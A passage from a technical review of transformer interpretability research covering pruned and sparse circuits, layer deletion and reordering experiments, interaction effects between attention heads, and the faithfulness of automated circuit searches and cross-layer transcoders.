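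Chang and Bergen evaluated each mask by correlating the surprisal (negative log probability) of the actual next tokens under the remaining subnetwork with their surprisal under the bigram table. The correlation levelled off at about 10 million weights in all the GPT-2 and Pythia models they tested, which ranged up to about a billion parameters. That is roughly 12 percent of the weights in GPT-2 small outside its embeddings. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17 percent of the weights reached a correlation of 0.959. The full model's correlation with the bigram table is 0.632, so the subnetwork isolates one part of the model's predictions and isn't a small copy of the model.

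By the end of training, 82 percent of the weights in Pythia 1B's subnetwork are in MLP layers, and the first MLP layer has more of them than any other. The first layer turns the vector for the current token toward a prediction of the next one, and later layers start from the result. Removing the subnetwork severely damages the full model. Nearly all predictions depend on this earlier step, which may help explain why removing the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small made the model choose the wrong name.

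The search is weaker evidence than the removal, because a search that can delete any part of the model can partly create the behaviour it is meant to find. It also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, especially when Chang and Bergen gave those models trained embeddings and unembeddings. The correlations were lower than in trained models, but a random model has no learned bigram mechanism to find.

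### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the training so that small circuits would form. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

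For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. Their nodes are smaller than Oskin's components because reading from or writing to a single number in the stream counts as a separate node. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that had learned the training data equally well.

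The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as a key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as a value, which it copies to the last token to select the matching mark.

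This is a circuit in the strict sense, because the head can't select the right mark without both neurons. Another of their circuits led to a prediction about the full, unpruned model. To determine whether a list needs one or two closing brackets, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full model did fail on such lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, as the circuit also implied.

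A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same capability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size improves its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that the method will ever produce a frontier model.

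The result does show that the number of components behind a prediction depends partly on training. Oskin found this in dense models too. Replacing the neurons' usual activation function with a sigmoid, along with some related changes, cut the net count from 53 to 34 and the number of upstream components a prediction drew on from 736 to 99. The model's overall quality stayed about the same.

### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

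*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment of Gao and colleagues on three tasks in English. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model, though on one task only two of them did. But the pruning method could produce circuits that the original model didn't use.

The clearest sign that pruning can mislead came from a nonsense task. In the original task, the model continues a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori changed the targets so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the original task. The larger circuit is somewhat reassuring, but the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule.

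Parts that survived pruning could also change their behaviour. In the original model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every token, and the answer was correct only because the remaining value channels were close to zero except on names. One node was positive for male names in the original model and negative for female names in the pruned one.

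Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names had different genders. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, or the one opposite to the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81 percent of those prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on the same-gender prompts.

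Normalisation explains some of this, because it divides a pruned stream by a smaller number, as it does after an ablation. This scales up the few surviving nodes, so they can seem to explain the whole prediction even when the deleted nodes contributed most of it. When Drori held the divisors at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits handled new prompts better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation can't be the only cause.

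These problems are with the pruning, so they don't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages. With averages, the pronoun task took about 100 nodes, and Drori suspects those circuits may have been more faithful.

A similar doubt applies to Oskin's eight components. Only the token's rank counts in that search, and the final divisor can't change which token ranks first, but the earlier normalisation steps still enlarge the surviving components' inputs. A comment on Drori's post raises the broader problem that, in a large network, a search can reach almost any result with a few nodes by deleting important ones whose effects cancel. The commenter recommends deleting random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the result can't depend on one convenient combination.

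Oskin's checks address some of this. Random sets of the same size never worked, and when Oskin moved a set to a context with a different answer, the set still produced its original token only 7 percent of the time. Drori's nonsense task suggests a more demanding check, running the same search for a token the model did not predict. If eight components were usually enough to produce that token too, the small sets would be a product of the search and would reveal little about how the model reached its own answer.

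## Removing, swapping and merging whole layers

The description of networks as ensembles began with experiments on whole layers in image classifiers. Veit and colleagues deleted layers from trained networks and found that most deletions hardly affected performance. Later researchers got similar results with transformers on ordinary text, but removing a single layer can destroy much of a transformer's ability to do arithmetic or write code. A layer can also be easy to remove for reasons unrelated to independent paths.

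### Paths through an image network

A residual network for images consists of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running sum, as transformer layers do. With three blocks and an input y0, the output is

y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)) + f3(y0 + f1(y0) + f2(y0 + f1(y0)))

As with transformer layers, n blocks give 2^n paths. Of the eight paths through three blocks, one uses no blocks, three use one, three use two, and one uses all three. In general, the number of paths that use k blocks is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), which is largest when k is near n/2. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95 percent of paths use 19 to 35 blocks.

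Veit and colleagues trained a network of this size to sort small images into ten classes, along with a 15-layer version of VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the output of the one before. Deleting any layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. As they deleted or reordered more blocks, the error rose smoothly, as it does when an ensemble loses members. Deleting ten blocks raised the error from about 6 percent to about 20 percent.

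They then measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights, along single paths of different lengths. It shrank roughly exponentially with length. Multiplying it by the number of paths of each length showed that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45 percent of all paths. To check this, they trained a network with only 23 of its 54 blocks active in each batch, so that the average path had 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96 percent, not significantly different from the 6.10 percent for normal training.

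Short paths are also the most likely to survive a deletion. If a researcher deletes d blocks, the share of paths of length k that remains is C(54 − d, k) / C(54, k):

| Path length | Left after 1 deletion | Left after 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% |

The gradients show which paths the network needs in order to learn. They are weaker evidence about which paths produce an answer in the trained network, because an essential step can have a small gradient. An example is the previous-token head that feeds a confident induction head.

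*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) provides a different kind of support by comparing a shallow, wide network with deeper ones. A 14-layer network with ten functions side by side in each block had an error of 6.42 percent. Two 110-layer designs with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.61 and 6.37 percent. The task therefore doesn't need 110 layers, but the deep networks may still use theirs.

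Much of this doesn't carry over to transformers. The image network assigns one of ten labels to a whole picture, while a transformer predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens at every position. The image network's blocks also combine nearby pixels in a fixed pattern, but the positions an attention head reads from depend on what earlier layers wrote, so deleting a transformer layer can redirect the heads after it. The range of 5 to 17 blocks depends on how gradients shrink in that image network, so it isn't an estimate of the length of the important paths in a language model.

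### Deleting and swapping transformer layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment in a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss).

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of text. They deleted each layer in turn, attention and MLP together, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. After most of these changes, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Models with more layers were more robust, and swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. The first layer was again an exception, as deleting it made the predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage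 in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues suggest that predictions go through four overlapping stages, in which the model joins tokens into words and names, builds features from them, turns these into candidate predictions, and then sharpens the result. They call the third stage "prediction ensembling", because many neurons in the second half of the model each promote certain tokens. To test this, they trained probes to read from neuron activations whether the text continues with the suffix "-ing". Probes that read several neurons did better than any that read one. This is weak support for an ensemble, because a probe with more inputs would usually do better in a sequential circuit too.

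### Redundant layers and small changes

Lad and colleagues suspect that these models tolerate deletions because training formed ensembles of shallow sub-networks. Two invented examples show how a layer can be dispensable without such ensembles. In the first, layers A and B each write 5 units of a signal for Italy, and a later layer gives "Rome" a lead of 6 logits if it receives at least 4 units, so either A or B is enough. In the second, A and B each add 0.2 logits directly to the lead and other layers supply the rest, so removing either one lowers the lead only slightly.

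| Layers skipped | Lead if A and B are redundant | Lead if A and B make small changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| A | 6 | 5.8 |
| A and B | 0 | 5.6 |

Skipping only A and checking the top token gives the same result in both examples. That result doesn't show that the paths are independent in either case. In the first example, the later layer needs what A or B wrote, so the prediction takes two steps in order. In the second, A's 0.2 might depend entirely on some earlier layer.

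Small updates can also explain why swapping layers does less damage than deleting them. Suppose the stream is a single number, 10. Layer A adds a tenth of whatever it receives, and layer B adds 1. Running A first gives 12 and running B first gives 12.1, so the swap changes the result by 0.1, while skipping A changes it by 1. If both updates are ten times larger, A adds as much as it receives and B adds 10. Running A first then gives 30, running B first gives 40, and skipping A gives 20. The swap and the deletion now each change the result by 10, even though A depends on B's output in the same way as before.

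Layers in deeper models make smaller changes. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle by which each layer rotates the residual stream in Pythia models. In the middle layers, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers in the model. This could be enough to explain why deleting a layer harms deeper models less.

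### Running the middle layers out of order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged many layers at once. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they kept some layers at each end in place and changed those in the middle, again without retraining. They ranked the changes by median performance on five benchmarks, from least to most harmful:

1. Run the middle layers side by side on the same input, average their outputs, and feed the average back in, for three rounds in total.
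2. Run them in random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Run them side by side once.
5. Skip them.
6. Replace each of them with a copy of the centre layer.

Reversing the layers worked better than skipping them, so they can still contribute when their input comes from the wrong layers. But they are not interchangeable, because replacing them with copies of the centre layer worked worst of all.

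The improvement from extra rounds is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. With one round, no middle layer can use another's output, but with three, information can pass through up to three of them in sequence, so the improvement might come from layers building on each other's outputs again. But averaging the outputs of ten layers also leaves only a tenth of their combined change to the stream, and each extra round adds some of it back. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of layers run side by side, which fits either explanation.

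Running layers in parallel lowered performance much more steeply on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, than on the other benchmarks, where the decline was gradual.

### What the second half of the layers does

The clearest evidence for parallel work comes from the later layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed those contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though it affected the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier one.

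As the ensemble description predicts, the late layers matter but mostly don't depend on one another. Csordás and colleagues also applied the unembedding to the stream after every layer, a method called the logit lens, to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the model, at about the depth where the layers became less dependent on one another. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

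Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Most layers in the second half had hardly any effect. Later tokens therefore depend mainly on what the first half computed at earlier positions.

The main figures come from ten GSM8K problems, though Csordás and colleagues report similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models. They also found specific pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, in which the later layer strongly depends on the earlier one, and they compare these pairs to induction heads. A model can contain such dependencies even if most pairs of layers have little effect on each other.

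### Tasks that take several steps

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test. News summaries stayed about as good unless the removal damaged the model's writing in general. This may be because a few badly chosen words do less harm to a summary than one wrong number can do to a calculation.

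The length of the answers could explain part of this. If each token has a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake, a 200-token solution is right only about 13 percent of the time. Shrestha and colleagues therefore gave Llama 200 short sums such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle still lowered accuracy substantially, so the damage affects the calculation itself. Removing layer 23 of Qwen caused a different failure, in which the model often left brackets unclosed in code.

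Retraining repaired only part of the damage. A pruned Llama model solved 0.9 percent of the GSM8K problems before retraining and 51.5 percent after training on solutions from the intact model, which solved 79.3 percent. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing one layer from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model also substantially reduced how much it gained from writing longer chains of thought.

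These results show that some layers are hard to replace, but not that harder problems pass through more layers in sequence. Researchers have tested that separately. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that Llama relied on later layers for questions with more steps or for harder maths. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point where layers stop erasing what is in the stream and start strengthening it. The table gives this point as a fraction of the model's depth for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. HellaSwag tests whether a model can sensibly continue an everyday description, and AIME24 is a school maths competition.

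| Parameters | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Hu and colleagues interpret such figures as showing that models don't adjust how much of their depth they use to a task's difficulty. Every model has a higher value on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but the value falls on the much harder AIME24. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more of their depth either, so their gains probably come from the extra text. Hu and colleagues concede that the measures are somewhat unstable. One based on the logit lens placed the transition in a small reasoning model at layer 1 for GSM8K and layer 24 for AIME24.

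*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly different result from a more controlled task. Each prompt describes a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model must give the resulting relation in a single token. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

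In patching experiments, information from the story also started to move between tokens at an earlier layer when the chain was longer. Curth and colleagues suspect the earlier studies missed such differences because they averaged over many tokens. When they trained all of a model's weights on the task, its use of depth followed chain length more clearly, but the model then did worse on chains longer than those in training. How much depth a model uses therefore seems to depend somewhat on difficulty, and training can strengthen this dependence.

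### Averaging or composition

If extra layers rarely carry out new steps, they must improve predictions in some other way. Liu and colleagues propose that similar layers make partly independent errors, which cancel when the model adds the layers' outputs together.

Suppose each of ℓ layers makes 1/ℓ of the required change, with an error of about 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum is typically √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near the best prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth is proportional to 1/ℓ and would halve if the number of layers doubled.

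To test this, they fitted a formula to about 200 measurements from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained at many sizes:

L = c₁/m^α + c₂/ℓ^β + c₃/D^γ + L₀

Here m is the model's width, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. They found β = 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with averaging. If each layer took one small step along a smooth curve, β should be about 3 at the end of training. If the layers built increasingly abstract features, β would depend on the data.

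They compared these possibilities in small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer one. When the large network's layers each had different random weights, β stayed close to 1. When its layers all had the same weights, the smaller networks had a smooth curve to follow, and β rose to about 3, but only after enough training. A value near 1 can therefore also come from unfinished training, and large language models usually stop training while their loss is still falling. Liu and colleagues also found that neighbouring layers in language models change the stream in nearly unrelated directions, which is separate evidence against a smooth curve.

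Liu and colleagues' case against composition is weaker. It relies mostly on the size of the change each layer makes, which is similar across the middle layers for 99.6 percent of tokens in Pythia 410M. But the size of a change doesn't show which earlier layers it depends on. They also allow for groups of layers with different jobs, with averaging within each group. When they gave Pythia 12B a prompt about the Space Needle, they found an early group that seems to recall facts about the tower and a later one that picks out "Seattle".

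Such groups would also fit a comparison by Csordás and colleagues, who tried to predict the stream in Qwen2.5 14B from the stream in the 1.5B model, using a separate linear map for each pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as though the larger model spread the same stages over more layers. But replacing all the middle layers with the centre layer was the most harmful change in the experiments on Llama 2, which suggests that the middle layers don't all do nearly the same job.

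### Shallow circuits and memory

Some writers on AI safety go further and describe a language model as a huge lookup table of shallow circuits that share the same weights. In their view, the model picks circuits that fit the current text, each circuit does a little computation, and longer reasoning consists of calling one circuit after another. A single pass has room for only a few steps, and the token it produces carries only about ten bits to the next pass.

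Critics reply that the model passes on more than the token, because attention also gives each layer access to what lower layers computed at earlier positions. If an early layer encodes at "Colosseum" that the text is about Italy, a later layer can use this fifty tokens further on, even if the word "Italy" never appears. Each position can pass on thousands of numbers this way.

This gives the model more memory, but it doesn't allow longer chains of steps. A head in layer 20 can read earlier positions only as layer 19 left them, so every step between positions also moves up a layer. A model with 80 layers can take at most 80 such steps before it has to write a result into the text and start again from the first layer. The skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B suggest that the practical limit is lower, because later tokens hardly use what the second half of the layers computed at earlier positions.

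The lookup-table view is also more compatible with the circuit description than it sounds. The name circuit in GPT-2 small includes a shallow chain of four heads, but their order matters. Some supporters conclude that safety training could remove harmful circuits one by one. Critics object that circuits that trigger one another can together do things that none does alone, so checking each one separately wouldn't be enough.

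### The three tests for whole layers

The order of neighbouring middle layers matters little on ordinary text, although this may be because each layer makes only a small change. Order matters more on maths problems, and the first layer has to stay first. Layers in the second half of the model depend less on one another even in their normal order, which is better evidence that they work in parallel than the small effect of swapping layers.

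Researchers have tested less directly whether the effects of removing single layers add up. In the image network, removing one block had no noticeable effect, but removing ten raised the error by about 14 percentage points, which suggests that the combined effect is larger than the sum. But small losses can go undetected in error rates, unlike in logits. Shrestha and colleagues explicitly don't assume that the effects add up. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) takes dependencies between layers into account when choosing which ones to remove from Llama 2 7B. With 5.5 billion parameters left, the model averaged 52.3 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.5 percent for the better of two other methods. The gain is small and might have causes other than accounting for dependencies.

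For most middle layers, removing the layer does little harm to the model's performance on ordinary text, but this is true of far fewer layers on arithmetic and code. Little harm doesn't show that another layer does the same work, because the removed layer may have been making only a small change. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to measure how much the layer normally adds to the residual stream and whether other layers add more once it is removed, as they have done for single attention heads.

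## What the cases share, and what one-path methods miss

Researchers have tested some of these cases much more thoroughly than others. In the table, "untested" means the published experiments did not include the removals the test requires.

| Case | Order | Additivity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in a two-layer model | Matters | Exact with attention fixed, should fail once attention can change | Several induction heads, but they share one previous-token head |
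| One-layer model with an MLP | Matters for some features | Roughly holds, on an indirect check | Untested for the important links |
| Name circuit in GPT-2 small | Matters between stages | Fails between stages, nearly holds within them | High for the name movers, low for the S-Inhibition heads |
| One-step recall | Matters on the subject route | Plausible but untested | Some, since later layers compensate |
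| Two-step recall | Matters on the Dallas prompt, less clear for longer questions | Untested | Depends on whether the model has a shortcut |
| Addition | Matters within each route | Untested | Many neurons per answer, but neither route replaces the other |
| Ordinary predictions | Matters for many top contributors | Fails, with the logit falling about half as far as attributions suggest | Separate small sets can each produce the token |
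| Whole layers | The first layer must stay first, later ones matter less | Barely tested | High on ordinary text, lower on arithmetic and code |

Every case combines steps that must happen in order with work done in parallel. In the name circuit, several attention heads share the work of each stage, and in one-step recall, the subject and relation routes run mostly in parallel. The cases differ most in redundancy, which also varies between the stages of the name circuit.

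The additivity column has the most gaps. To fill them, researchers would have to remove parts together as well as individually, but most standard methods change only one component or connection at a time.

### Two paths, each on or off

Suppose an output depends on two paths, A and B. The output might be the sum of their contributions, require only one of them (an OR gate), or require both (an AND gate).

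| | Sum | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both paths on | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only A on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output with only B on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of removing A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Gain from restoring A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction between two paths is the drop in performance from removing both, minus the sum of the drops from removing each alone. It is zero if the effects add, positive if one path can compensate for the loss of the other, and negative if each path depends on the other.

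The last row describes the reverse experiment, which starts with both paths off and switches A back on. Removing A compares "both on" with "only B on", and restoring A compares "only A on" with "neither on", so the two experiments test A in different surroundings. The results differ by exactly the interaction:

gain from restoring A = cost of removing A + interaction

Path B can also stand for everything else in the model. A researcher who both removes and restores one component therefore learns how strongly it interacts with the rest of the model as a whole, but not which parts it interacts with.

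With three paths, even testing every pair can miss an effect. If any one of the three paths is enough, removing one or two changes nothing, and removing all three lowers the output by 1. Every pair has zero interaction, and the whole effect is in a three-way term. In general, the drop from removing a set of paths is the sum of the drops from removing each path alone, plus an interaction for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. For a three-way AND gate, each single removal lowers the output by 1, each of the three pairs has an interaction of −1, and the three-way term is +1, so the total drop is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The three-way term is also +1 for the three-way OR gate, so its sign doesn't distinguish AND from OR, as the sign of a pair's interaction does.

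There are 2^n ways to switch n paths on and off. For the 26 heads of the name circuit, that is about 67 million.

### What each method can find

The same reasoning shows where the standard methods go wrong.

| Method | Finds | Can miss | Can miscount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | What a component itself adds to a logit | Components that act only through others | Gives full credit for output that later components partly cancel |
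| Removing one component | Every part of an AND gate | Members of an OR gate | Charges the same loss to every link in a chain |
| Restoring one component | Every member of an OR gate | Parts of an AND gate | Credits the same gain to every spare |
| Path patching | The effect of one connection while the other heads keep their usual outputs | Connections that can cover for each other | Treats MLP layers along the route as part of the connection |
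| Automated search by removal | Connections in AND gates and sums | Some or all members of an OR gate | Reports one of several equivalent circuits as the only one |

Counting the same effect more than once can be as misleading as missing a component. When two heads form a chain, removing either one eliminates the same contribution to the logits, so adding the two effects counts that contribution twice. If any one of three heads can produce an output of 1, restoring each alone and adding the results gives 3 instead of 1.

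All of these methods work when the paths' effects simply add, however many paths there are. A thousand independent paths that each add 0.01 to a logit may be tedious to list and hard to detect above noise, but measuring them one at a time gives the right answer.

### Interactions in the name circuit

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt repeats a name and the other contains three unrelated names. The researchers removed each head from the original run and, separately, restored it in the altered run.

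Removing name mover 9.9 lowers the correct name's lead by 0.29 logits, while restoring it raises the lead by 2.58. The difference, about +2.28, is the head's interaction with the rest of the model. The paper gives this quantity the opposite sign for single heads. Head 9.9 ranks twelfth in importance by removal but first by restoration.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern, so neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. When heads are ranked by the effect of removing them, all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are among the top 26 in the model. Restoring one of them alone gains almost nothing, because the altered prompt has no repeated name for it to help detect, and only head 5.5 stays in the top 26.

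The two rankings agree much better when the two prompts are similar. If they differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation between them is 0.996 in GPT-2 small. For the name task with three unrelated names it is 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it falls to 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with a general result. For two paths that each carry a single number, it comes down to

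interaction = −(change in A) × (change in B) × (average mixed curvature of the output)

Mixed curvature measures how much the effect of A changes as B changes. An AND gate can be written as the product ab, which has a mixed curvature of 1. Both paths change by 1, so the interaction is −1. An OR gate can be written as a + b − ab, which has a mixed curvature of −1 and an interaction of +1. The sum a + b has no mixed curvature and no interaction.

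Similar prompts make the first two factors small, but they aren't necessarily the better choice. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the rankings nearly matched, but removal then ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26. The rankings agree partly because both prompts contain a repeated name, so comparing them can't reveal the heads that detect the repetition.

Removing two heads at once shows whether they interact. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads have negative interactions, as expected in a chain. Backup head 10.2 has a total effect of 0.05 logits while the name movers work and 0.31 once they are removed, an interaction of +0.26. But 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, interact with the name movers by at most 0.02 logits in either direction. Their total effects hardly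 depend on whether the name movers work, although a head's direct contribution can still grow when the name movers are removed, as Gong and colleagues found for the backups as a group.

The sign of an interaction alone doesn't identify the arrangement. Every S-Inhibition head has a positive interaction with every negative name mover, as members of an OR gate would, but these heads don't compensate for each other's removal. The negative name movers lower the right name's score partly because of the S-Inhibition heads' signal, so without head 8.6 they lower it by about half as much. The invented spare and opponent in the account of self-repair also both have an interaction of +2.

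The circuit also interacts with the heads outside it:

| Heads removed | Drop in the right name's lead (logits) |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.8 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.4 |
| All 144 heads | 3.7 |

The drops from removing each group alone sum to 6.2 logits, so the interaction is −2.5. No simple AND gate could produce these numbers, because removing all the heads does less damage than removing the circuit alone. The other heads add 1.4 logits while the circuit works, but they push the model toward the wrong name when the circuit is removed. A faithfulness test removes those 118 heads while keeping the circuit, so it measures only their helpful effect.

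### Why automated searches find different circuits

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by manually removing groups of heads. Automated searches mostly test connections one at a time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows what such searches recover from AND gates, OR gates and sums, which the paper calls ADDER gates.

A greedy search, such as the widely used program ACDC, tests connections by removing them one at a time, and discards each one whose removal barely changes the output. Suppose two connections form an OR gate, so that either one is enough to produce the output. The search discards the first because the second still produces the output. Removing the second as well then changes the output drastically, so the search keeps it. In the opposite order, it would have kept the first. The result looks like a single chain, and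 which chain it is depends on the order of the search.

Faster searches use a gradient to estimate the effect of removing a path. They miss both members of the OR gate, because slightly weakening one path changes nothing while the other still works. A third approach trains a mask that switches connections on or off, and may keep either member depending on the mask's starting values.

Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces an output includes every connection in its AND gates and sums but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the output includes every connection in the OR gates and sums but only one from each AND gate. For example, suppose A1 and A2 must both be on to activate B1, either A3 or A4 activates B2, and the output is B1 + B2. The first circuit can leave out A3 or A4, and the second can leave out A1 or A2, so each misses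 a different part of the mechanism.

To solve this, they run the search twice, once by removing connections and once by restoring them. A connection found only by removal counts as part of an AND gate, one found only by restoration as part of an OR gate, and one found by both as part of a sum. They tested these labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For sums, removing two did more damage than removing one.

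The combined search also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits for the name task with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between each pair. For circuits of 1,000 connections, the combined search lowered the average difference by about 22 connections for ACDC and 90 for the mask method.

These results don't establish how many AND and OR gates GPT-2 small has, because the proportions depended heavily on the search method. The labels also depend on keeping the same number of connections from each search. If one list is longer, some connections that belong to sums are mislabelled as AND or OR. The three categories also don't cover a head whose harm depends on another head. The combined circuits are more complete than ordinary ones, but Chen and colleagues concede that they reproduce the model's output no better.

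### Attribution graphs can shorten a sequence

Attribution graphs map features instead of heads, but they also lose information. Pruning distorts ensembles the most. Suppose one feature contributes 4 to a logit and 20 others contribute 0.05 each, for a total of 5. Removing the smallest contributions that add up to a fifth of the total removes all 20 small contributors and leaves what looks like a single path. The graph also can't show what influenced its error nodes, so a chain that runs through an error node appears to start there.

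A more serious problem is that the transcoder can replace a two-step computation with one-step routes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, demonstrates this in a small network whose authors set every weight by hand. The network receives four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d:

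1. In the first layer, two neurons detect whether a and b differ by computing max(0, a − b − 1) and max(0, b − a − 1). Two more do the same for c and d. In each pair, one neuron outputs 1 if the inputs differ, and both output 0 if they match.
2. In the second layer, one neuron adds these four outputs, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. It is active only if both pairs differ.

The second step is an AND gate that needs the results of the first, and the network fails when the connection between the layers is cut. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs, with enough pressure to use few features, reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that give a positive answer, and wrote the final answer directly into the second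 layer's output. A researcher who read only this transcoder would see parallel one-step routes, although the network takes two steps.

Training encourages this shortcut. Each active feature adds to the penalty, but an already active feature adds less by writing to another layer than a new feature would. The penalty usually depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the penalty is √4 = 2, whereas four separate features writing one such vector each would have a total penalty of 4. Transcoders trained separately for each layer can't use this shortcut, and in this test they recovered both steps. However, earlier work had shown that per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too.

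The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoder spread them evenly across layers. In Gemma-2 2B, the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder made nearly all of the contribution to the top token, while all layers of the per-layer transcoder contributed.

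The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2 2B completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model had memorised the licence. According to the post, nobody knows the true computation in Gemma, so the cross-layer graph could still be right.

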